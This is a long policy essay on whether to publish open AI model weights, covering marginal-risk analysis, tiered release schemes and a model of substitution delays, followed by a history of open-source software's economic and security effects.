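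Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, lists destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control over AI as separate catastrophic risks. Publishing dangerous weights would increase the risk of chaos, while leaving them with a few companies would increase the concentration of power. He would keep such weights closed but take the decision about releasing them away from the companies, and has called for a public agency similar to the US Food and Drug Administration.

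Seger and colleagues argue that open release spreads less power than its supporters think. Outsiders can adapt a published model, but few have the money, chips and staff to train the next one. The original developer can also build other people's improvements into its products and hire programmers who already know its tools. They suggest spreading control by other means, such as democratically chosen boards and public deliberation about major releases. Researchers could study closed models through special interfaces, with an independent body deciding who gets access so that developers could not favour their friends.

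These measures would give the public more say over what developers build, but would help customers less. A British bank that cannot download a model still needs permission from a company or an agency to use it.

So far, Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. The evaluators could expose a bad decision, but the role Amodei describes does not include the power to overrule one. Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

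## The case for judging each release by what it adds

Some researchers would judge each release of open weights separately, rather than argue about openness in general as supporters and critics often do. They think the general question has no answer, because a small translation model and a model that can break into a power company's network have little in common except that people can download them. They would weigh each release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools, against the benefits it adds.

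In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues called marginal risk the critical question and said evidence about it was quite limited. In 2026, the American Action Forum still considered the evidence of marginal risk limited and in some cases speculative.

### Estimating marginal risk in six steps

In October 2023 researchers at MIT studied what a malicious user could learn from open language models about making pandemic viruses. They concluded that governments should stop powerful weights from spreading, but they had not checked how much of the same information was already on the internet. RAND, a research institute, and OpenAI then made that comparison. According to Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), neither found that people using language models did significantly better than people with only the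 internet. That finding is out of date because those models were far weaker than today's, but a study of current models would be just as hard to interpret without the comparison.

To prevent such mistakes, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted threat modelling, which security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. Their method has six steps, illustrated here with phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or install harmful software:

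1. Name the threat and the attacker. "Cybersecurity" is too broad, because phishing and finding flaws in software are different threats, and a lone criminal has fewer resources than a state.
2. Establish how much harm occurs without open models. Criminals sent phishing emails long before language models existed.
3. List the existing defences. Email providers scan messages, and operating systems warn users about dangerous downloads.
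4. Estimate what open models add. If a filter catches phishing emails whoever wrote them, a model that writes them may add little. Analysts should also compare open models with closed ones, whose safeguards sometimes fail.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, perhaps by using the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast models will improve.

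Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of different dangers against these steps and found six incomplete. They said these six did not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk, but they did not say the studies were wrong.

They also worked through two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because they knew of no criminals who had succeeded with open models, attackers already had tools for this, and defenders could run the same searches on their own software. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models let unskilled users produce pictures of a specific person, and many of these models run on a laptop or phone. It was too late to stop the models from spreading, so they recommended acting against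 the versions tuned for this purpose and the sites that distribute the images.

The first result depended on a stated assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. The flaws that Anthropic's Mythos found in 2026 are a good reason to repeat the analysis. Stanford HAI had warned that a low marginal risk today does not prove that later models will be safe.

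### Matching access to risk

A developer needs more than an estimate of marginal risk to decide whether to release a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues say their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits, count what society loses when a developer withholds a model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of. Proposals for tiered release are meant to turn risk estimates into decisions.

Özcan and colleagues would let developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models could stay fully open. If a frontier model passed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could let only verified researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to health data. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, an isolated system that lets them use the model without receiving its weights. If no form of open release were safe, the developer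 would not publish the weights, even if most of the world never got access to them.

They want government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biology to set the thresholds, because companies now make inconsistent decisions. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, yet anyone could download DeepSeek's updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests. Those tests do not measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common test existed to compare the two models' risks.

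With verified downloads, a single recipient who leaks the files makes the model open to everyone. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, from early 2023, as evidence that limits on who may have the weights are hard to enforce. A sandbox avoids this problem, but its users lose the independence that many customers want from open weights.

Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI published a more detailed scheme in November 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish green models in full, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should suspend the release of red ones. The framework recommends testing the most dangerous version that a well-resourced team could make by fine-tuning, rather than the version the developer publishes. One skilled team can remove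 the safeguards and share the result with people who could not have removed them. An open model should therefore enter a stricter zone at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

The scheme also accounts for how well society can absorb harm. A model that can provide detailed information about viruses is less dangerous if companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are buying. But people in any country can download the weights, so defenses in the least prepared countries matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against harm from AI.

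Z.ai has tried staged release itself. It gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then opened its paid service more widely, and published the weights last.

### Whom does withholding delay?

Restricting a model gains time only if it delays the people who would misuse it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that it delays only people who have no other route to a comparable capability. A state or a large criminal group may steal a closed model's weights, distil the model, buy access through a middleman or run a foreign open model. A volunteer who maintains open-source software has fewer options, so withholding could delay the volunteer for longer than the state.

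In Commey's mathematical model, each group finds substitutes at a steady yearly rate, λ. If t years are split into n short intervals, the chance of finding a substitute in any one interval is about λt/n, so the chance of finding none in t years is about (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. The average wait for a substitute is 1/λ years.

Someone who still lacks a substitute after t years would have had the capability if the developer had published the weights at the start. So e^(−λt) is also the share of a group that would have the capability after t years if the developer had released the weights at the start, but not if it had withheld them.

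For the baseline, Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers (λS) and 0.70 for ordinary defenders (λD), without measuring either. The average waits are then about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The rate is near zero for opportunists, such as petty criminals who would misuse a free model but would not bother to steal one.

| Group | Rate | Newly equipped, after half a year | After one year | After two years |
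|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunists | Near 0 | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |

After one year, 61 percent of the sophisticated attackers would have a substitute even without the release, compared with only half of the defenders. Release therefore makes a difference to a larger share of the defenders than of these attackers, which supports openness.

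Harm by opportunists can reverse that conclusion. In an invented example, equipping every defender would prevent 100 units of harm, and equipping every sophisticated attacker would cause 100. Under the one-year figures, release prevents 50 units and causes 39, a net benefit of 11. Almost all the harm that opportunists could do with the model counts against release, because they had no other way to get the model. If they would cause 12 units, release does more harm than good.

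Irreversible harm can also reverse the conclusion. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that does 12,000 units of harm is an expected harm of 12 units, enough to cancel the benefit. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, the decision may depend almost entirely on such an estimate. Commey's model takes this as an input, so the estimate has to come from elsewhere.

Defenders also lose their advantage if they find substitutes faster than attackers do, or if the model is much more useful to attackers. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers, so release adds slightly more to their capability than to that of defenders.

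### When a head start works

A developer can also offer a defender-first window, in which chosen defenders use the model before its public release, much as Anthropic gave Mythos to selected firms. The window protects people only if the defenders use the model to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes before attackers get the same capability.

Suppose the chosen defenders finish this work at a yearly rate μ, and the developer releases the model after τ years. The chance that a typical defender finishes during a very short interval dt at time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that sophisticated attackers still have no substitute at that moment is e^(−λSt). Multiplying the two, and adding up the results for every moment from the start to the public release, gives the chance that the window works:

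∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) e^(−λSt) dt = μ/(μ+λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λS)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defender would beat the attackers if there were no time limit. The second is the chance that one of them finishes before the public release.

If the window τ is half a year and λS stays at 0.95, the window works about 74 percent of the time when μ is 4, meaning defenders need three months on average. It works about 32 percent of the time when μ is 1, meaning they need a year on average. These values of μ and τ are illustrative, since nobody has measured how fast defenders turn access to a model into protection.

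A longer window gives slow defenders only limited help. With μ at 1, they would succeed only 51 percent of the time even if the window were unlimited, because attackers would often find a substitute first. Under these assumptions, paying for faster repairs would help more than postponing the release. Commey recommends tying the release to results, such as tested repairs and protected systems.

The formula describes one typical defender, but the success of a few large companies does not protect the hospitals and small firms that never received the model. It also leaves out faulty repairs and the risk that a recipient leaks the model.

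### Comparing four policies

To compare whole policies, Commey adds estimates of the other benefits of access, the harm from opportunists and the disadvantage of being unable to recall the weights. The table gives each policy's score at the baseline, in arbitrary units where higher is better. The last column shows how often each policy scored highest when Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs.

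| Policy | Baseline score | Best in |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window, then release with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The best window at the baseline lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation, partly because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. The percentages in the last column depend on the range of values Commey chose for each input, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3 percent with wider ones, where it was almost level with immediate safeguarded release at 33.4 percent.

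The scans are more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access was best in 2.5 percent of cases when misuse by opportunists was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 percent when it was in the highest. The speed at which attackers found substitutes had a smaller effect. Controlled access was best in 25.3 percent of cases with the slowest attackers and 12.9 percent with the fastest. Release could therefore still do harm even if a government is right that its rivals will soon have a similar model.

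Much of the result depends on the assumed benefits of openness. At the baseline, Commey assumes that safeguarded open weights bring about four times the yearly benefit of controlled access, for reasons such as privacy and competition. The scans change the size of this advantage but never give a closed model the greater benefit. Controlled access came out ahead in 31.5 percent of cases when the advantage was in the smallest quarter of its range, compared with 6.5 percent when it was in the largest quarter.

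Safeguarded release also does well because Commey assumes in the baseline case that removable safeguards prevent 62 percent of misuse by opportunists. That is optimistic if Tse and colleagues are right that skilled teams will publish versions without safeguards, because an opportunist could then download the altered version as easily as the original.

A third assumption in the model is that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently of each other. A foreign company that publishes strong weights supplies both on the same day, and the gap between λS and λD shrinks if most substitutes arrive this way. Some gap would remain, because a state can buy the hardware to run these models more easily than a small hospital can. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. When Commey allowed for delays between publication and effective use, immediate release beat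 the defender-first window only if defenders could use the weights effectively sooner than sophisticated attackers could.

### How small risks add up

Critics of release object that marginal risks accumulate. If each of ten successive releases raises the total risk by 5 percent, each looks minor, but together they raise it by 63 percent. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so a developer can always say its model adds little to what is already available. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to boiling a frog slowly, and says that companies or regulators must first set a level of risk they will tolerate.

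Tse and colleagues accept the objection and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. But under their scheme, the further a model is below the closed frontier, the less testing it would get. As the frontier advances, a model that gets only light testing in two years may be more capable than today's best model. Only the scheme's fixed red lines, which describe unacceptable outcomes such as serious help with biological weapons, would keep the standard from loosening.

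A fixed limit causes a different problem if only some developers respect it. Commey considers the case where a hostile state already has an adequate substitute. Withholding another model then does not weaken that state and deprives defenders of a tool, so it is justified only if the harm it prevents from everyone else outweighs that loss. In that case, marginal analysis would often favour release, even above the fixed limit. Supporters of the limit therefore need the kind of international agreement that Bengio wants, or must argue that opportunists alone are dangerous enough to justify withholding.

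### Judging before anyone can measure

The other main objection is that nobody can measure these quantities well before a release. Zhang notes that researchers often disagree about what people could do without the model and rarely state which attacker they have in mind. A test that shows little danger from a lone amateur does not measure the danger from a funded team with a year to spare. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker's skill, knowledge, money and available time before testing begins, much as medical researchers register a trial's design in advance.

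Testing altered versions is also expensive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that the open ecosystem contains thousands of models of many designs, and that evaluators have to pay for the fine-tuning themselves to test for tampering.

Commey lists six unmeasured quantities, including how long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes and how many people would misuse a model only if it were free to download. The measured capability lag does not show how long substitution takes, because attackers may have stolen a closed model before a comparable open one appeared, and defenders may need months to get the open one working.

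Both supporters and critics of open weights can cite this uncertainty. Supporters worry that reviewers will record possible disasters in detail and overlook benefits spread across thousands of small users. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2023 that licensing rules and liability for other people's misuse would burden open developers most. Critics reply that doubt should count against release, because a developer can release a withheld model later but cannot recall a released one. That reply is strongest when the possible harm is catastrophic and no substitute exists. It is weaker for a model that resembles several others already available, because waiting then delays the benefits and prevents little harm.

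Better records would narrow the disagreement. Commey wants developers to document who received a model early, how soon they had protection in place, and how often closed models refused legitimate security work. Without these records, outsiders cannot tell whether releasing a model to defenders first protected anyone or merely gave a few organisations privileged access.

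## How open source came to run the internet and the cloud, and who gained

The July 2026 letter's comparison with open-source software draws on decades of history. Governments paid for much of the early software. Companies later gave code away to help sell something else or to weaken a competitor, and some of the largest profits went to firms that had written little of the code they sold.

### Berkeley's free networking code

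Computers on the internet exchange data by following a set of rules called TCP/IP. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for the early work on these rules and for the software that spread them.

By 1979 DARPA's research centres were using many incompatible computers. When a centre replaced an old machine, its largest expense was adapting its research software to the new one. DARPA didn't want to depend on a single manufacturer, so it decided the centres should share an operating system, the software that manages a computer's hardware and runs its other programs. It chose AT&T's Unix and from 1980 paid a group at the University of California, Berkeley, to improve it. *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix* (McKusick, 1999), written by one of the group's programmers, describes this history.

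A DARPA contractor gave Berkeley an early version of TCP/IP, which Berkeley's programmers built into their version of Unix and made faster. They released the result, 4.2BSD, in August 1983 and issued more than 1,000 site licences within eighteen months. Most companies that sold Unix computers shipped 4.2BSD instead of AT&T's commercial version, which had no networking. FreeBSD's *The Design and Implementation of the 4.4BSD Operating System* calls the Berkeley code the main reason that TCP/IP became so widespread.

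Berkeley gave users all of the source code, but they also needed an AT&T licence, which kept getting more expensive. Companies that wanted to sell networking products for personal computers asked Berkeley to release the networking code separately, since none of it came from AT&T. Berkeley did so in 1989, and let anyone use, change and resell the code without royalties if they credited the university. McKusick recalls a fee of $1,000 for a tape, though the original announcement, Karels and McKusick's *V1.73 (BSD Networking Software, Release #1)*, lists a fee of $400. Buyers could give copies away, but several hundred organisations paid Berkeley anyway. A manufacturer could now add networking to a product for little more than the cost of adapting the code.

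Berkeley then tried to free the rest of its system. Volunteers rewrote AT&T's utility programs from their published descriptions, in return for credit, and Berkeley released nearly everything in 1991. An AT&T subsidiary sued, but under the January 1994 settlement Berkeley had to remove only three of about 18,000 files. By then many of the same users were turning to Linux, a free alternative that a student in Helsinki had started in 1991.

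### Apache and Linux

A web server is a program that sends web pages to people's browsers. One of the first came from a University of Illinois supercomputing centre funded by the National Science Foundation and the state government. The university licensed the centre's browser, Mosaic, for millions of dollars, but let anyone use and change the server program for free.

The server's lead programmer, Robert McCool, left in 1994 to join Netscape, a browser company. People who ran websites kept improving the server, and by early 1995 there were eight versions, each with features that the others lacked. *Digital Dark Matter and the Economic Contribution of Apache* (Greenstein and Nagle, 2013) reports that the eight teams merged their work so that they could share improvements. They called the result Apache. The contributors needed a good server for their own sites, so they gained more from each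 other's fixes than they could have earned by keeping their own fixes secret.

In 2013 Apache, an open-source web server program, ran 57 percent of the million busiest websites. IBM had built a commercial product on it. Businesses selling online still had to buy computers and pay staff, but they didn't have to buy web server software.

Linux began as a hobby, but large companies later paid for much of its development, with IBM among the most important. Wladawsky-Berger (2010), who led IBM's Linux work, recalls that by 1999 research institutions were linking cheap Intel computers running Linux into supercomputers, and internet companies were using similar machines to run websites. IBM commissioned two studies, and both recommended adopting Linux across its products. The company announced in January 2000 that it would do so, and planned to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001.

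IBM made its money from hardware and consulting as well as software. Because Linux was free, customers had more to spend on hardware and consulting, and IBM could share the cost of developing the operating system with outsiders. Linux also helped IBM take business from rivals. The Scandinavian telephone company Telia said it would replace 70 servers from Sun, which sold its own version of Unix, with one large IBM machine running many copies of Linux.

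Linux became a standard because it ran on almost any manufacturer's computer. Few people ever used it on personal computers, but Google's Android system later brought it to most of the world's smartphones.

### Xen, Kubernetes and the cloud

Cloud companies rent out computers by the hour. To do this cheaply, they need to divide one powerful machine among several customers who cannot see each other's data. A program called a hypervisor does this by creating virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer.

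In 1999, researchers at the University of Cambridge proposed renting out computers for minutes at a time. They then wrote Xen, a hypervisor that slowed programs by less than 2 percent, and released it as open source in 2003. The university lists two British government research grants for the work, worth about £458,000 together. Intel and the storage company Network Appliance also sponsored it. Intel had a reason to help because it sold the processors Xen ran on. It later added features to them that made virtual machines work better.

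Amazon used Xen to build EC2, the rental service it opened for testing in 2006. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Beta* offered a virtual machine for 10 cents an hour. It mentions a customer who analysed brain scans and needed 15 to 20 machines for a couple of hours every few weeks. At Amazon's price, 20 machines for two hours would cost $4. Without such a service, the customer would have had to buy machines that stood idle most of the time.

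Amazon later replaced Xen with a system of its own. All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020) explains that ordinary hypervisors needed a lot of tuning to serve many cloud customers at once, and that Amazon designed its own system, Nitro. Xen, which was free, had helped Amazon enter the business, and once Amazon was large enough, it could afford a replacement that its competitors could not copy.

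Google was behind Amazon in cloud computing, so it gave away Kubernetes in 2014. Kubernetes manages containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. It assigns each container to a machine and replaces any that fail. Google had run its own services this way for years with a secret system called Borg. In *From Google to the world* (2016), McLuckie, one of the founders of Kubernetes, recalls that when his team proposed releasing something similar, the sceptical response was that Borg was "one of our most important competitive advantages".

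Another founder, Joe Beda, said in Increment's *Joe Beda* (2021) that Google wanted customers to change how they ran software so that it would no longer have to compete with Amazon on Amazon's terms. He said Kubernetes would have had much less effect if it had run only on Google's cloud. A Google product director told Business Insider that giving Kubernetes away was the fastest way to reach as many users as possible.

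By July 2016 more than 830 people had contributed to Kubernetes, and Google had handed control of the project to an independent foundation. Companies that adopted it could move their software between clouds more easily. Google had succeeded in setting a standard, but Amazon, its largest competitor, sold its own hosted version of Kubernetes and stayed well ahead of Google in cloud computing in the years that followed.

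### How much the shared code is worth

Official statistics measure most products by their sales, so free software hardly appears in them. In *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software*, Wladawsky-Berger (2024) describes the best-known attempt to fill this gap, a 2024 paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. They identified the open-source programs companies use from two sets of data, one from firms that scan commercial software for other people's code and the other from scans of nearly nine million websites.

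The researchers then counted the lines of code in each program, estimated the hours needed to write it, and multiplied those hours by programmers' wages. Writing all the widely used programs once would cost about $4.15 billion. If every company had to write its own copy of every program it used, the total would be $8.8 trillion. Under other assumptions, the first figure ranges from $1.2 billion to $6.2 billion and the second from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. About 3,000 programmers, or 5 percent of the total, produced 96 percent of the value to users.

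The $8.8 trillion is about 2,100 times the cost of writing the software once, because the calculation counts that cost again for each user. If open source disappeared, companies would instead buy software from someone who had written it, or write it jointly. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, points out that the value falls to $177 million in the original paper's appendix, which assumes that one firm recreates each program and sells it to the others.

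The lower figure is also doubtful. Companies would hardly spend $4.15 billion writing software to earn $177 million from it, and a seller without competitors could charge a great deal. The gap between the two estimates mostly reflects different assumptions about what would replace open source. *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source* notes that both estimates exclude operating systems, so neither counts Linux.

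Studies of single products give smaller but firmer numbers. Greenstein and Nagle sampled 1 percent of public web servers in the United States and estimated that official statistics had missed between $2 billion and $12 billion of value from Apache, equivalent to 1.3 to 8.7 percent of the country's stock of packaged software. *Hidden Software and Veiled Value Creation* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2021) examined US web servers from 2001 to 2018 and found more than $4.5 billion missing from the statistics. A European Commission report estimated that open source added €65 billion to €95 billion to the EU economy in 2018, when companies there invested about €1 billion in it. None of these estimates subtracts the cost of security failures in widely shared code.

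The benefits also vary greatly between users. In a separate study of American firms, Nagle (2019) found that using more open source raised productivity only at firms that already had technology and skills suited to it. Even at those firms, a 1 percent increase in use raised productivity by 0.002 to 0.008 percent. He later wrote that about a quarter of the firms had gained measurably.

These studies support the claim that a country's economy gains when its companies use shared software. They provide much less evidence on whether the software's origin matters, since Apache is free to German and American companies alike.

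### France's rule for government buyers

Nagle (2019), in *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, also tested whether a government could turn open source into a national advantage. In September 2012 the French prime minister told government departments to save money by favouring open-source software when they bought or overhauled their systems. Nagle studied what happened to the rest of the French economy.

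He counted contributions to open-source projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, by people who gave their location. He compared the change in France after the rule with the change in 20 other countries over the same period. As a check, he built a "synthetic France", a weighted mix of other countries whose combined record matched France's before the rule. He found that French programmers made at least 50,000 more contributions a month than they would have without the rule. Hiring programmers to write the extra code would have cost about $20 million a year, on the cautious assumption that each contribution was one line.

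Italy had passed a very similar law a month earlier, but officials largely ignored it, and contributions from Italy did not rise measurably. This suggests that the French increase did not simply come from a trend that had led both countries to pass such laws.

Anyone in the world could use the extra code, so Nagle looked for benefits that stayed in France. His estimates are:

| Outcome | Yearly effect of the rule |
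|---|---|
| Companies using open source | 0.6% to 5.4% more |
| New IT start-ups | 9% to 18% more |
| People in IT jobs | 6.6% to 14% more |
| Software patent applications | 5% to 16% fewer |

Nagle considers the fall in patents a possible benefit, because some economists think software patents slow down innovation.

The evidence for these effects is weaker than the evidence for the effect on contributions. When Nagle compared France directly with the other countries, he found no significant rise in the share of companies using open source. His positive estimate combines his calculation of how many contributions the rule caused with the general relationship between contributions and use.

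The jobs estimate is hard to believe. Nagle calculates that each year the rule brought in 883 new contributors and created 42,000 to 90,000 IT jobs, or 48 to 102 jobs per new contributor. He argues that GitHub shows only some of the new contributors and that companies using more open source would also hire more people. But the 23 to 42 extra start-ups could account for only a few thousand jobs even if each hired 100 people. France's IT employment probably rose for other reasons too.

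If the smaller effects are real, they support a policy of using open software more than one of publishing it. French departments could choose programs from any country, and France probably benefited because more of its people learned to work with them. A government could also encourage such learning with foreign open models.

### Why cloud companies took so much of the profit

An open-source licence lets anyone sell a service based on the code, including companies much larger than the one that wrote it. In 2018, the database company MongoDB announced a new licence, and its co-founder Eliot Horowitz complained in the announcement that cloud companies could "capture all of the value while contributing little back". The new licence requires a company that sells MongoDB as a service to publish the other software it uses to run that service, which most cloud companies would refuse to do. MongoDB's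 *Server Side Public License FAQ* argues that small firms were keeping their software closed because they feared this kind of competition.

Elastic, the maker of the search program Elasticsearch, adopted a similar licence in 2021. Amazon had been selling a hosted version of Elasticsearch since 2015. It responded by creating a fork, a separately developed copy, from the last version released under the old licence, as InfoQ (2021) reported. Elastic had also sued Amazon over the Elasticsearch trademark, and the companies settled in 2022, according to a note added to the blog post *Amazon*, in which Elastic's founder defended the new licence.

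The Open Source Initiative does not recognise the new licence as open source. One critic told Data Center Knowledge that such companies use open source to attract customers and then "pivot and make it proprietary". Both complaints have some merit. Amazon profited from work it had not paid for, but Elastic and MongoDB had won many of their users by promising that anyone could profit from the software without paying.

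The economist David Teece explained in 1986 why inventors often lose out in this way. He argued that if competitors can easily copy an invention, the profits tend to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, meaning the other things a customer needs to use it. His examples included the British company EMI, which introduced the CT scanner but soon lost the market to firms with better sales and service networks in hospitals.

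A company that rents a hosted database is paying mainly for complementary assets: computers that rarely fail, staff who fix them at night, security checks, a single bill, and storage close to its other data. Amazon already had the data centres and the customers, so it could host another free program at little extra cost. MongoDB and Elastic had the programmers who knew the code best, but Amazon could hire programmers more easily than a small software company could build data centres around the world.

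Developers of open software can still make money if they have a complementary asset of their own. Red Hat sold support for Linux, and IBM bought the company for $34 billion in 2019. MongoDB built a hosted service, Atlas, which now brings in most of its revenue. Both MongoDB and Elastic grew to more than $1 billion in yearly sales after their disputes with the cloud companies. In 2024 Elastic restored an open-source licence as one option for its code.

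Developers of open-weight models face the same problem with more money at stake. The largest models need data-centre chips, so the owners of those chips are in a strong position no matter who trained the model.

### Did openness put America ahead?

American companies have earned more from open source than companies from any other country. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 percent of the cloud market even in Europe. The July letter attributes this to America's openness.

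Some of the open technology behind the internet and the cloud came from Europe. Linux came from Finland, and Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Xen, open-source software that lets one server run several virtual machines, came from Britain and helped two American companies build large businesses. Its inventors founded a company, XenSource, and sold it to the American firm Citrix for $500 million in 2007. Citrix later estimated that Xen played a part in more than $1 billion of its business each year. Amazon used Xen for free to run its cloud computing service, EC2, which had as many as 454,000 servers by 2012, according to an outside estimate that the University of Cambridge cites.

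Europe had many programmers who understood the code. The European Commission counted at least 260,000 people in EU countries who contributed to GitHub projects in 2018. But European start-ups had less venture capital than American ones and had to sell across many countries with different languages and laws. China had capital and a huge home market, and Alibaba and Tencent built large cloud businesses there with much of the same open software. All three regions had access to the code, so access cannot explain why their cloud industries developed so differently.

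Public research money also helped the United States. DARPA and the National Science Foundation paid for Berkeley Unix, the early internet and the first version of Apache's code. Korkmaz et al. (2024) note that public spending has produced many open-source tools that businesses later adopted. This spending would have trained programmers and created new technology even if universities had sold the results, but fewer companies would probably have used them.

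The careers of the people who wrote this software are the best evidence that its country of origin matters. Bill Joy, who led the Berkeley Unix work, joined Sun Microsystems in California in 1982, and Sun became one of the leading sellers of Unix computers. McCool and several colleagues took their knowledge of the web to Netscape, which sold more than $500 million of software in its third year. Beda left Google and started a company to help businesses use Kubernetes, and VMware bought the company in 2018. People who write a program understand it before anyone else, and they often start or join companies nearby. A country gains from this only if it has companies ready to hire them and investors ready to fund them, which is why Britain gained less from Xen than it might have.

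The software record supports part of the signatories' argument. Openness made it cheaper to start internet companies, and America had more people and money ready to start them than any other country. The record does not show that America gained its lead because it was more open than others, and no one can test whether it would still have gained that lead if networking code had been closed in the 1980s.

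### What a government can cut off

Leadership can also mean power over other countries. American restrictions have affected three open projects since 2019, and each case shows what a government can still control once code is public.

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted American exports to Huawei, then the world's second-largest phone maker. Huawei's phones used Android, whose basic operating system Google publishes as open source. American export rules generally do not cover published code. But Google keeps its app store, maps and email closed, along with background services that many other apps need, and it had to stop supplying these for new Huawei phones. Huawei kept using the open part of Android, and that September it launched the Mate 30 without Google's apps.

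Few customers in Europe wanted a phone without Google's services, and Huawei's sales there fell sharply. Chinese customers hardly noticed, because those services were already unavailable in China. In 2020 the United States also cut Huawei off from advanced chips, so the loss of Google's services explains only part of the later collapse in its phone sales. The US decision to withhold Google's closed services also gave Huawei a reason to replace them, and it built its own app store and operating system, HarmonyOS. The early phone versions reused Android's open code, but by late 2024 Huawei was releasing one that did not run Android apps.

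In the second case, in October 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, removed about a dozen programmers from the project's list of maintainers, who review changes to particular parts of the code. Most had Russian email addresses. He cited "various compliance requirements". Another developer, James Bottomley, later explained that American sanctions limited cooperation with people who worked for sanctioned companies, and that Linux had to obey American law because much of its infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the United States.

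Under the sanctions, the Russian programmers could still download, use and change Linux, but they lost their authority over the official version, which makes it harder to get changes accepted. An organisation whose changes are not accepted has to maintain a private version, adding the changes again to every new release. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), in *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*, describes a Linux Foundation survey of 567 organisations in which each private version took about 60 hours of work per release to maintain. The foundation has an interest in a high number because it wants companies to contribute more, but a state could supply the labour even if the number were much higher.

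RISC-V shows how fear of export restrictions can drive a project abroad. It is an open instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor can carry out, and chip designers can use it without paying a licence fee to a company such as Arm. Researchers at Berkeley began it in 2010 with some funding from DARPA. An American foundation whose members included Alibaba and Huawei managed the standard. After the United States restricted exports to Huawei, some foreign members worried that American restrictions might disrupt RISC-V too. No government had restricted the foundation's work, but it announced in late 2019 that it would move to Switzerland and completed the move in March 2020.

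In 2023 American lawmakers from both parties urged the Biden administration to limit American companies' cooperation with China on RISC-V, a published standard for processors. They feared that China would use it to stop depending on Western chip designs. But Chinese companies already had the standard and were designing chips with it. Limiting cooperation could keep American engineers out of the meetings that decide what the next version contains, which would leave more of those decisions to Chinese members.

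## Whether open inspection makes software and models more secure

Supporters of open weights also borrow a security argument from open-source software. They say that when anyone can inspect a program, more people look for flaws, so its programmers find and fix them sooner. The record of open-source software supports the more limited claim that published code is easier to check and repair. Someone still has to do the checking, and attackers can read the code too. Open inspection helps less with AI models, because people cannot read weights the way they read code.

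### "Many eyes" and Anderson's reply

The best-known form of the argument for open inspection comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote in the 1990s that all bugs are shallow to many eyes, meaning that if enough people look at a program, each flaw will be obvious to one of them. Cryptographers have followed a related rule since the nineteenth century. They assume the enemy knows how a cipher works, so they rely only on keeping the key secret. Opponents of open source reply that attackers can study published code as closely as anyone else.

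In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argues that these two effects cancel out under ideal conditions. If a random test has a small chance Eᵢ of exposing bug i, the chance that the bug is still hidden after t tests is about e^(−Eᵢt). Testers find the obvious bugs early and the rare ones late. When Anderson adds up the bugs that remain, the chance that the next test exposes one is about K/t, where K depends on how good the code was at the start. Doubling the testing therefore halves the failure rate.

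Suppose working without the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the testers had the code and the attackers don't, the attackers' success rate falls to K/(λt), and secrecy helps. But if the testers also worked without the code, their t tests were only as effective as t/λ tests with it. That leaves λ times as much for the attackers to find, but they are λ times slower at finding it, so their success rate is K/t again.

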